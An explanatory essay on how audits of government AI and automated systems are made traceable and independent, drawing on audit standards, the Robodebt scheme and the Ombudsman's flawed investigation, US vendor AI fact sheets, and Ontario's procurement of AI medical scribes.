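# Traceability and separation of roles in audits of government AI systems

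## What an AI audit is, who takes part and what makes it traceable

An AI audit is a systematic, independent examination in which an auditor gathers evidence to judge whether an AI system meets stated criteria. Governments use AI and simpler automated systems to score offenders, choose tax returns for inspection, check benefit claims and advise the officials who make decisions. Supreme audit institutions, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, are independent public offices that audit a government's accounts and share the job of checking these systems. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, note that these offices still follow standards that were not written with AI in mind, and that the public sector has no standard requirements for AI audits.

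An AI audit fits the older definition of an audit. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), which sets out common principles for the world's supreme audit institutions, defines an audit as a methodical process in which the auditor gathers evidence and weighs it objectively, to judge whether the facts, or the information reported about them, meet established criteria. The criteria are benchmarks that an auditor may take from a law, a standard or good practice and should show to the report's readers. Without them, an auditor can describe a system but cannot judge whether it conforms. For a system that scores benefit claims, one criterion might be that the score does not use nationality.

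Auditability is the capacity of a system, together with the processes around it, to undergo such an examination. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, which concerns what information about a system is available, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system works. Even if nobody can explain why a neural network gave one claimant a score of 81, an outsider can still audit the network, provided its operator kept the inputs and scores and allows tests. Open code helps an auditor very little if nobody recorded which version was running during the period under audit.

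An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures a property of a system, such as the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly. The people who built the system can run it, and it need not end in a verdict. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, draw on aerospace to set three conditions for an audit. The auditor must be external and independent. The process must be systematic and traceable and follow a standard or certification scheme. The evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so a failure of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. For example, even if a benefits model does very well on test data, an auditor cannot learn from that result what caseworkers do once a claim is flagged.

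Monitoring is the operator's continuous watch over a running system. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian government on its computer systems, tells public bodies to monitor their AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) for drift from their goals, misuse of tools and slow responses. Unlike an audit, monitoring has no end date and nobody signs an opinion on it, but an auditor may well want its records as evidence.

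### Builders, operators and auditors

INTOSAI identifies three parties to any public-sector audit: the auditor, the responsible party and the intended users of the report, who may be a parliament, an oversight body or the general public. With AI, the responsible party is usually split between the builder, which is the company or team that makes the system, and the operator, which is the public body that uses it on real cases. Either or both can be the auditee. The people affected, such as a claimant whose payment stops, are not a separate party, although they belong to the public that may read the report.

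These roles can overlap. In an invented example, a city council pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and uses a score from 0 to 100 to choose which claims its caseworkers should reopen, flagging those that score 70 or more. If a software firm builds the score, the council runs it and the national audit office examines it, each role belongs to a different organisation. If the council's own data team trains the model instead, the council is both builder and operator, and every answer the audit office gets about the score comes from one organisation. If the council also hands the examination to its internal audit unit, which reports to the chief executive who ordered the score, one organisation holds all three roles. The overlap is less visible if the council hires the software firm to write the yearly review of the score's accuracy, because the firm then judges its own product with next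 year's contract at stake.

Separation of roles means that different parties build, operate and audit a system, so that nobody judges their own work. Verma and colleagues find that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because organisations seldom share the results. Outside auditors also vary in their independence, since they may depend on the auditee for fees or access.

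Even with three separate organisations, the auditee may do the measuring. INTOSAI distinguishes two types of engagement. In an attestation engagement, the responsible party measures its own performance against the criteria and presents the result, and the auditor then gathers evidence on that result. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Financial audits are always attestation engagements, so starting from the auditee's figures is not improper. The problem arises when the auditor relies only on self-reporting, which is what the auditee says or writes about its own system. If the auditor only reads the council's validation report and interviews its data team, all the evidence is self-reporting.

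Auditors can easily come to depend on the operator they are auditing for information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum that can question the agent, discuss its answers and impose sanctions. The agent knows what it did, but the forum can often learn the details only if the agent cooperates. A supreme audit institution with strong legal powers is better placed than a journalist or a claimant, but its staff must usually still ask the operator where the records are.

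### Tracing a decision and tracing a conclusion

A decision or conclusion is traceable if records show what produced it. In an AI audit, this applies both to decisions made with the system and to the auditor's own conclusions. If a council reopens a claim, someone must be able to trace that decision to the input, the model version, the rule and the person responsible, so that the claimant can find out why it was made. If an auditor calls a score fair, readers of the report must be able to trace that conclusion to the records it is based on.

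One of the more detailed public lists of what to record is the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025). The standard consists of required criteria, recommended criteria and explanatory notes, and the notes are not mandatory unless the text specifies otherwise. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 7*, on version control, public bodies must capture the information that went into a decision or outcome. Together with the logging notes in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, on auditing, this gives the council roughly the following list for one reopened claim:

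- the claimant's data as they stood on the day, with a date and time, because her recorded income may have changed since
- the version of the model, with its training data, training algorithm and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training)
- the score, and the action that followed
- the official who approved the model and its training data
- for every later change to the system, who made it, under what authority and why

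The cut-off of 70 should have its own entry because Statement 7 does not name such thresholds separately, and a council could flag thousands more households by lowering its cut-off to 60 without changing the model.

The items on the list do not all have the same force. Version control across a system's whole development is a required criterion, but capturing approvals appears only in its explanatory notes. Recording predictions and actions in the audit log appears in a note to a criterion that is only recommended, and another note describes logging inputs and outputs as something a public body may enable or disable. Public bodies therefore have a firmer duty to know which model was running than to keep what it produced. The version-control criterion also exempts third-party software products, on the ground that other controls already cover them, so for a score that the council buys from a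 firm, much would depend on how good those controls are. The Digital Transformation Agency lists automated decision-making, and scripts or processes that a person could repeat by hand, as outside the standard's scope, even though a simple formula can cut off a benefit just as a neural network can. Public bodies may still choose to apply the standard to these systems and processes.

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added a supplement on AI agents in June 2026. Public bodies must make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, even where the agent acts on its own across many steps. In its notes, the agency calls for records that link that person's accountability to the agent's actions.

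To trace an audit conclusion, the auditor has to keep records too. INTOSAI expects the file to contain:

- the audit strategy and plan, and with them the criteria
- the procedures, with their timing, scope and results
- the evidence behind each conclusion
- the reasoning behind every significant judgement call

Under INTOSAI's standard, an experienced auditor with no prior knowledge of the audit should be able to understand it from the file. For an AI system, the file also needs to record the version the auditor tested, the exact inputs and the system's answers, because the builder may update the model before the report comes out.

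*Statement 4* requires the auditee to ensure end-to-end auditability, which the Digital Transformation Agency defines as the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes throughout the system's life. The statement's notes suggest keeping documents that demonstrate conformance and a trail from the first requirements to the effects in operation, reviewing logs regularly, and using independent auditors. These provisions are weaker for an outside auditor because the operator draws up the documents as agreed with its accountable official, a senior executive of the same public body, which gives the auditee a large say in what there is to find. The advice on independence is also optional, because it appears only in the notes.

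The second kind of tracing depends on the first. If an auditor concludes from 500 sampled claims that the score treats disabled and other claimants alike, but the log is missing the model version for 200 of them, nobody can tell which model the conclusion applies to.

### Evidence, from most to least dependent on the auditee

Evidence about an AI system comes in five broad kinds. The table orders them by how much the auditor depends on the auditee, from most to least, and uses the invented council as the example.

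| Kind of evidence | In the council's case | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | A manager explains in an interview that a caseworker reads every flagged claim | The speaker |
| Documents | The design specification and the validation report | The writer, and anyone who can edit or backdate the file before the auditor receives it |
| Logs | Dated entries of inputs, scores and actions | Whoever administers the logging system, at the council or at the firm |
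| Outputs that the auditor elicits | Scores for made-up claims that the auditor submits | Whoever runs the system, by connecting the auditor to a different version or by recognising the test claims |
| Inside access | Code, data and the model, which the auditor runs again | Whoever supplies the copy, by handing over one that differs from the live system |

Financial auditors have long ranked evidence in a similar way. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of company audits, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Asking the company's staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works. An auditor also cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same, so ten interviews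 with the council's data team cannot replace one test. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, requires government auditors to find out what officials did to check that the information they hand over is reliable, and to assess the credibility of testimony.

An audit can easily satisfy these rules on paper without independently checking the council's work. Brand and colleagues describe one recommended procedure for AI audits in which the auditor collects documentation from the auditee, checks it against the requirements and then verifies the evidence, for example by interviewing key people and reviewing the system's bias testing and data protection assessment. If the council did the bias testing, all three examples depend on information from the council. Recalculation or what the PCAOB calls reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out a procedure that the company's staff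 performed first, would give the auditor an independent check. For the benefits score, that means computing the error rates again from the raw claims.

The later kinds of evidence also have weak points. The PCAOB warns that people may perform a process differently when an auditor is watching, and an operator who knows about a test can likewise adjust the system to perform well during it. With inside access, it is still uncertain whether the copy on the auditor's machine matches the system that scores real claims. Less dependence also does not always make evidence more useful. Tests with made-up claims show how the system scores today, but only a log can show how it scored a particular household's claim last year. An auditor who wants to know why the council chose a cut-off of 70 will have to read documents and ask people.

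### Integrity and coverage

Someone may have changed a record the auditee supplies after its creation (a problem of integrity), or the record may leave something out (a problem of coverage). The PCAOB addresses both by requiring auditors who use information that a company produced to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. A newer paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from, and must test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling. According to the PCAOB (2025), this paragraph applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The council would be in the same position as such a company if it imported income data from the tax authority and gave the auditor an extract.

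Cryptographic hashes and signed statements from a computer's hardware can help establish a log's integrity by exposing a later edit or a swapped program, but they do not improve its coverage. Suppose the council's score flags 2,000 of the 40,000 households, and caseworkers find errors in 1,200 of those claims. The log holds a full, unaltered entry for each of the 2,000, so an auditor can see that three flags in five were right. But the auditor cannot tell from it how many errors the score missed, because nobody reopened the other 38,000 claims. If those contain 300 errors, the score caught 80 per cent of all errors, but if they contain 4,800, it caught only 20 per cent. The auditor can distinguish these cases only by checking a random sample of unflagged claims, which creates evidence the council never had.

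Gaps of this kind can arise without dishonesty, often when somebody decides during the system's design which records to keep. In the Australian standard's notes on human oversight, for example, the Digital Transformation Agency advises public bodies to record the subsets of inputs and outputs that may result in harm, so that people can audit or contest them later. Whoever picks the subsets has to guess in advance where harm will occur, and an auditor who receives only those records has to rely on that guess.

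### How research on AI audits measures up

Davis and colleagues looked for their three conditions in the research literature. Their August 2026 review covers system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They started with 4,259 documents, most of them from database searches in late 2024, and kept 58. All 58 covered more than the model, because the reviewers had selected for that. The collection did badly on the other two conditions.

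Over half of the documents name no explicit auditor role. Where several people share the work, as is usual, it is often unclear who leads the audit and who answers for the result. The system's own developers take part in 46.6 per cent of the audits, and nearly three-quarters of the audits are internal. Davis and colleagues attribute this largely to insiders' access to the data and the model, and conclude that in most cases "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents cite an established standard or certification. Together, the documents contain more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess. About two-thirds are concepts or proposals that nobody had yet applied (65.5 per cent in the review's results, "over 66%" in its discussion).

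These figures describe published research, mostly academic, rather than the work of audit offices. Only three of the 58 documents (5.2 per cent) concern public services. Journals also reward new methods, so a high share of proposals is not very surprising. The finding about roles is harder to discount, since an author who has thought about independence would presumably mention who the auditor was.

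An "audit" of a government system may be an outside examination against published criteria, the builder's own tests, or a method that exists only on paper. Whether the system is a debt-recovery scheme, a probation formula or a purchasing agent, the reader has to establish from the record who supplied each piece of evidence, who could have altered it, who appointed the auditor and who could end the appointment.

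## Robodebt and the investigator who relied on the department's documents

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, both designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and law behind the benefits.

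The scheme used a fixed rule and no machine learning. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in the federal public sector, describes the steps in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The system took the annual income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. It compared each share with the income the person had reported to DHS for that fortnight. Where the share was larger, DHS invited the person to explain the gap. If they could not show their figure was right, DHS demanded money back.

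Australian law tests income fortnight by fortnight, so averaging goes wrong when earnings are uneven. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. In each of those 13 she correctly reports zero income and receives the $500 she is entitled to. The tax office has only her total income for the year, $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would be reduced by $450, to $50 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850, although she owes nothing. At first the system also automatically added a ten per cent recovery fee for people who did not respond, which would bring her bill to $6,435.

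If her employer had given the tax office the exact dates of the job, the system could have averaged within those dates and avoided this error. A casual worker with irregular shifts would still have been at risk of it. Either worker could correct the record by entering pay details online, but the reviews went back to 2010–11, and DHS had stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers.

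DHS staff had long used averaging by hand when they had nothing better, but automation increased the volume. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported that DHS had previously investigated about 20,000 income mismatches a year and planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. In 2016 the online system sent debt notices to 126,571 people. After the scheme collapsed, the government reported more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Canberra Times reported that more than $750 million was wrongfully recovered from 381,000 people.

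### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints about federal agencies. Its staff told the Parliament of Australia that they had received 331 complaints about debts raised by the online system between November 2016 and March 2017. On 11 January 2017 the office told both departments that it was investigating on its own initiative, under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act 1976. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, led the investigation and signed the report.

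The Ombudsman's office drew on the complaints, met legal advocacy services and community organisations, and spoke to other oversight bodies, including the national audit office. But the investigators relied on DHS briefings and documents, and on advice from DSS lawyers, to understand how the system calculated debts and whether the law allowed it.

On 30 January the Ombudsman's office also sent DHS an outline of its report and invited comments. That afternoon, a DHS national manager told colleagues that they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report", because investigators short of time could copy and paste the department's wording. Another senior official wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness, and objected to words such as "improve" and "clarify" because they implied that something was wrong. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s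 report* (2022) reports that a former DHS official readily admitted under questioning that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman. Auditors ordinarily check drafts with the auditee for factual errors, but the emails show officials using that step to remove criticism.

The investigators did not know the history of the legal question. In December 2014, DSS lawyers had advised that the legislation would not support using averaging to work out entitlement. A former DSS director later called the advice "black and white", SBS reported. In February 2015, DHS told ministers in a brief that DSS thought the law needed to change.

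After the Ombudsman's investigation began, DSS obtained a second legal advice. A policy official asked whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort", when no better information existed. On 24 January 2017 a DSS lawyer answered yes, "on a general basis", without details of the data or the period. She later testified that the official had conveyed that the department needed some legal justification.

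On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office first asked DSS for any legal advice on averaging, "either in the past or in the context of" the online system. The DSS lawyer found the 2014 advice and thought the request covered it, and her manager agreed. A policy officer at first argued that the request covered only averaging as a last resort, because the Ombudsman's email had repeated DHS's statement that it had always used averaging that way. By repeating the auditee's description of its own practice, the investigators had given the auditee a reason to hand over less. The officer then changed his mind, and by the morning of 23 February a draft reply included both the 2014 and 2017 advice. The reply that DSS sent that afternoon, cleared by a deputy secretary, contained only the 2017 advice.

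The investigators noticed the gap themselves, because the papers DHS had given them included a February 2015 brief to ministers that mentioned a change in the law. On 24 February they quoted the brief to DSS and asked for the advice behind it, along with any related notes and emails. On 1 March DSS sent both legal advices and explained that it no longer thought new legislation was necessary because DHS had supposedly adjusted its process after DSS raised concerns.

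The drafts of that explanation show how weak its basis was. The officer whose team wrote the first version testified that he had no personal knowledge of the matters in it. His team wrote that it was "unclear" whether DSS had misunderstood the proposal in 2014 or DHS had changed it later. A DSS group manager commented that both had happened, and the next version omitted the doubt. Nobody attached a record of the change that DHS had supposedly made. DSS also withheld the instructions given to the lawyer in 2014, which could have shown the investigators that she had been asked about much the same scheme.

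### The 2017 report and its use

Glenn published the report on 10 April 2017. He made eight recommendations, mostly about letters, usability, the recovery fee and help for vulnerable people. He wrote that his office had examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". With that qualification, the finding is compatible with the woman's $5,850 debt, because the system divided and subtracted correctly and the only information it had was an annual total. Glenn did warn that incomplete information could affect a debt, and that averaging had overstated some debts and favoured other people.

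A draft of the report raised the question of legality, but the final version left it out. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) gives Glenn's account: his team had doubts, "but we couldn't land a crisp, contrary view", so he concentrated on how DHS ran the scheme. He accepted that he should have said plainly that the report did not deal with legality, so that people would not read too much into it.

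People did read too much into the report. The government, including the minister responsible, cited it in defence of the scheme, and DHS resumed the system, which it had paused in January for improvements. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission, nine years later, summarises the report as having determined that the system complied with legislative requirements. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) published a follow-up on whether the departments had carried out the eight recommendations, and was pleased to find significant progress. That November the Federal Court declared, in orders the government had consented to, that averaged tax data could not establish that the claimant in the case owed a debt. barnoldlaw (2021) reprints the Ombudsman's later account of those orders.

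### What the later inquiries found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with compulsory powers, criticised both sides of the 2017 investigation. It found at least seven reasons why Glenn should have doubted the scheme's lawfulness, including that his own staff were unconvinced by DSS's legal advice. In its view, the investigation did "more harm than good" because it helped those who wanted the scheme to continue deflect criticism.

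The inquiry referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter, which Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported as public in April 2026. Three of the referrals concerned dealings with the Ombudsman. The inquiry found that the DSS deputy secretary and the DSS group manager had knowingly misled him, and that the DHS secretary had stopped staff from answering a request for legal advice so that the Ombudsman would not learn the scheme was unlawful.

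The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. Its Inspector then found that the Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent delegate reopened the matter. A deputy commissioner ran the new investigation, Operation Myrtleford, and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. He found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The DSS deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, first by leaving out the 2014 advice and then by clearing an explanation she knew was misleading. A DHS general manager had misled DSS officials in 2015 by telling them the proposal would not involve averaging.

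The other four were cleared, so the two inquiries disagree on two of the three referrals about the Ombudsman. The evidence shows that the group manager took over the subject only about three weeks before Christmas 2016. She asked colleagues how DSS had come to accept the scheme, and one of them could not remember. The account she passed on came largely from another colleague, who had written it mainly from memory because he had thrown away his notebooks.

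No prosecution followed. The commission makes its findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The case against the deputy secretary depended on her own evidence to the commission, including an admission that she had probably left out the 2014 advice. The commission's governing Act makes that evidence inadmissible against her in criminal proceedings. The deputy commissioner thought that without it, a jury could not rule out that someone else had removed the advice, or that the deputy secretary had believed the explanation. The general manager's case failed for the same reason.

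### The consultants' undelivered report

While the Ombudsman was investigating, DHS also paid the consulting firm PwC $853,859 before tax for what the firm's proposal called an "independent review" of the department's compliance and fraud work. PwC planned to ask what legal basis the department's compliance rules had, but the scope did not include whether averaging produced accurate debts. The DHS general manager who set the scope testified that he was buying "arms, legs and brains" more than a finished product.

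The PwC team worked inside DHS, near the deputy secretary responsible for the scheme. She repeatedly asked for changes to its presentation for the minister. Late one evening she suggested that PwC add, if it was the firm's view, that putting the process online had been the right approach. A PwC partner agreed 13 minutes later. By the end of April another partner was asking how far the firm was "selling the message" of the deputy secretary instead of presenting its own analysis.

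PwC had a 106-page draft by 30 May 2017. It judged the intent of the measures sound but concluded that the implementation needed a redesign. DHS never received the report, but it asked PwC to bill the second half of the fee, and paid. About a week before the draft was ready, DHS had also given PwC a second work order, for help with implementation. According to Crikey (2023), the Royal Commission found that around 6 June the DHS secretary told a PwC partner not to finalise the report. The inquiry inferred that she wanted to hide the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman, whose report had by then been public for eight weeks. The anti-corruption commission looked for a written instruction at DHS and PwC, found none, and cleared her of corrupt conduct. PwC had no practical independence from DHS, because the department set its questions, housed its staff, edited its slides and controlled its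 next contract.

### Evidence the Ombudsman could have used

Unlike PwC, the Ombudsman's office had statutory independence and legal powers, but it did not use those powers fully. When the first request arrived, the DSS lawyer told colleagues that it was informal. The Ombudsman could instead issue a formal notice, which would leave DSS very few grounds for withholding anything. The second request also came by email. A formal notice would have increased the risk to whoever removed the 2014 advice, but officials would still have done the searching, and other evidence depended less on their honesty.

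The Ombudsman could have drawn a random sample from the 126,571 people with debt notices and recalculated each debt from pay records. DHS had no equivalent figure. It reported that about 20 per cent of cases ended without a debt once the person had been in contact, and Glenn accepted that this was not an error rate. The 20 per cent left out people who never answered the letter and received a false debt, because nobody checked their cases. Recalculation would have been laborious, since many people no longer had their payslips and investigators would have needed to approach employers. It would also have measured only inaccuracy, because averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage whether or not the law permits it.

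**Tribunal case files.** People could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which neither department controlled. On 8 March 2017 one of its members ruled that averaged income was too uncertain a basis for a debt. DHS's lawyers advised against an appeal, and by 19 April staff were compiling a list of ten decisions against the online system. The March ruling came only a month before Glenn published, and his staff would have had to ask the tribunal or the claimants' advocates for it because first-level decisions were not readily accessible to the public.

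**Outside legal advice.** This was the easiest of the three and depended least on the auditee. A lawyer needed only the Social Security Act and a description of the averaging rule, and the investigators had both. They had already asked DHS at a briefing on 6 January which provision allowed averaging. According to the Royal Commission, Glenn should have seriously considered getting advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, or at least formally recommended that DHS get an outside opinion. DHS's chief counsel had recommended a full external review on 23 January, including whether averaging was lawful, but the department did not commission one. Glenn could also have referred the matter to the tribunal, and he testified that with hindsight he would have done so.

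### Whether a watchdog can presume candour

In the Ombudsman's defence, an office that handles complaints about a whole government has to presume that officials answer honestly. Most do, and an investigator who treated every document as suspect would finish very few cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme needed 380 compulsory notices, more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses to reconstruct what had happened, which no ombudsman could do routinely. On this view the fault lies with the officials, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) states that they did not act in good faith and hampered the office's ability to judge whether the scheme was lawful.

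The argument is convincing for January 2017 but much less so for March. By then the investigators had found that DSS's first reply was incomplete. They had two legal advices that seemed to conflict, and the only explanation came from DSS, which had left one of them out. A presumption of honesty no longer justified relying on DSS alone, and the investigators could have started by getting one outside opinion.

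Most of the Royal Commission's recommendations on the Ombudsman aim to make departments more reliably candid with the office. The Commission recommended that departments and their staff be legally required to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman's power to obtain information match the Auditor-General's. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*, a committee report, covers a bill to enact both, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission considers that the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman have since been implemented. The Royal Commission also recommended that the Ombudsman log every communication with a department under investigation. A log makes it easier to prove later what the office asked for and received, but it will not include a document that nobody mentions. The Commission further recommended that the government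 consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. These two measures would give outsiders evidence of their own.

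## Suppliers' own claims in US fact sheets and Ontario's medical note-takers

A department designed Robodebt for its own use, but public bodies more often buy their AI systems. The first outsider to look closely at such a system is usually the official deciding whether to buy it, who depends largely on information from a vendor that wants the sale. In 2026, researchers in the United States and the audit office of the Canadian province of Ontario each examined how reliable that information is.

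### What vendors disclosed on 39 fact sheets

The GovAI Coalition is a group of US state and local governments that formed in 2023 to develop tools for governing AI. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as the system's purpose, training data, performance and any independent evaluation. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used it. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition, which keeps a public, searchable registry of completed sheets. The coalition mostly checks that each sheet is complete, and each government has to judge the answers for itself.

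Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 fact sheets that vendors submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored them separately on a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy organisation, and settled their disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information and a 3 meant substantive disclosure. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

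Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 sheets scored 3 on intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 sheets scored 1. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without specifying what they showed. Ten more sheets scored 2, typically because the vendor named the type of data, such as public government webpages, but these vendors rarely explained how they had obtained the data or which people it described. Many vendors left the field for their responsible AI policies blank, gave a broken link or replied that the work was in progress.

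Of the 39 sheets, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing". For a chatbot, that figure could refer to questions about office opening hours or about eviction law. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an agency could not repeat a test or use it to compare products. One vendor answered the performance question by reporting a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time, which is useful to a buyer but does not measure whether the reports are correct.

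The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed. The researchers did not test any of the systems, so a detailed but false answer could have earned a 3. All the vendors in the sample had chosen to fill in the form, and companies that avoid such schemes may well disclose less. The researchers volunteered in the coalition, attended its meetings and shared early findings with its leaders. If these ties influenced the scores, they presumably raised them, which makes the low scores easier to believe.

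### Why vendors hold back

Vendors said in interviews that they were cautious partly because they assumed anything they wrote to a public agency could become public under records laws and reach a competitor. Small firms without much legal support worried about this most. One vendor regarded its methods as its "edge" and would not put them on the form. Because the registry is searchable, vendors also treat the fact sheet as an advertisement that may be a customer's first sight of the product. Some buyers want little more than an advertisement. A finance specialist at one city, for example, cared only how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

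Other gaps arise because vendors lack the information, not because they are reluctant to share it. Many vendors build on a large model from another company and cannot find out what data that company used to train it, so better wording on the form would not help.

Kuehnert and colleagues defend the sheets as a way to start a conversation. One vendor, for example, wrote that it manages bias through a "mandatory human review process", and an official can ask what the reviews involve. A city privacy specialist said one vendor made an imperfect but honest effort because it trusted the city not to use its answers against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the sheets alone, and local governments not to treat them as a technical evaluation. They expect that agencies will also need independent audits, pilots or tests.

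This defence is reasonable for an agency whose staff have time to ask follow-up questions and can understand the replies. Interviewees on both sides doubted that many agencies have such staff. The replies can fill gaps, but they still come from the vendor. They may also be harder to trace than the fact sheet, since a vendor that keeps details off a public form for fear of records laws has the same reason to keep them out of an email. A city that buys a system after a telephone call may have learned a good deal but have no record of it to show an auditor two years later.

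### How Ontario chose its AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had more leverage over vendors than the coalition has, because it could refuse to approve them. It was buying AI scribes, which record a clinician's conversation with a patient and draft the medical note. The Ministry of Health started and partly funded the programme. Supply Ontario ran a competition and drew up a list of approved vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists may buy, though they can also buy elsewhere. According to *Tender-20123*, the agency's page for buyers, the list took effect on 27 April 2025 and runs for three years.

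Shelley Spence, the province's auditor general, examined that competition as part of a wider audit, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, which she published on 12 May 2026. In this direct engagement, her staff interviewed officials and read the bids, the supporting documents and the evaluators' comments. They list no tests of their own on the scribes, so their knowledge of the software came from the purchasing file. Spence also obtained a written statement from the ministry in charge of AI policy that it had handed over everything it knew that could significantly affect her findings, which is also self-reporting.

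The competition had two stages. In the first, vendors attested that their systems met certain requirements, including security controls and the ability to produce comprehensive notes. Those that did so moved on to the second stage, where evaluators awarded up to 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
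| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Security controls, apart from the next two rows | 63 | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Independent audit report on security (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 7 |
| Acceptance of Supply Ontario's contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

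A vendor needed 371 points for approval, and no criterion had its own minimum. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy, security controls (63 points) and bias controls would lose 93 points and could still reach 437, 66 above the pass mark. If it also had no independent security report, threat assessment or privacy assessment, it would lose another 30 points and could still pass with 407.

These totals assume full marks on everything else, which few bidders would get. The average approved vendor scored 405. Without its points for accuracy, security controls and bias controls, it would have scored 342 and failed. If it had lost only its points for accuracy and bias controls, it would have scored 387 and passed. An ordinary bidder could therefore have made the list with worthless notes and no controls against bias.

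A company's presence in Ontario, including its ownership and the location of its headquarters, was worth 159 points, about eight times as much as the accuracy of its notes. A company with no ties to the province and full marks on everything else would have scored exactly 371, the pass mark, and losing one more point would have kept it off the list.

Spence recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. Supply Ontario disagreed, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave them enough weight. That argument depends on the first stage being reliable, but vendors passed it on the basis of their own claims. The agency did accept her other proposal, to set minimum scores in future AI purchases. This is arguably the more useful change, because a bidder that scores below the minimum for accuracy would be excluded, however few points accuracy carries.

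### Two recordings and a signed promise

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The vendors ran them through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from Ontario Health and from OntarioMD, which advises doctors on adopting scribes, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. Their comments on the 20 vendors that went on to win approval recorded these errors:

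- Nine scribes invented information. Some added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and there was a note of "no masses found" although the recordings contained no such discussion.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of these did so in both.

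All 20 made at least one of these kinds of error. The evaluators noted the errors, but accuracy carried so few points that their comments made little difference to the outcome.

Two recordings are too few to show that a scribe is good, though they are enough to reveal a poor one. A scribe that makes mistakes in one note in ten would still produce two clean notes 81 per cent of the time. The test also cannot give an error rate for ordinary appointments. Every vendor's scribe processed the same conversations, so one drug with a difficult name could account for many of the 12 wrong drugs.

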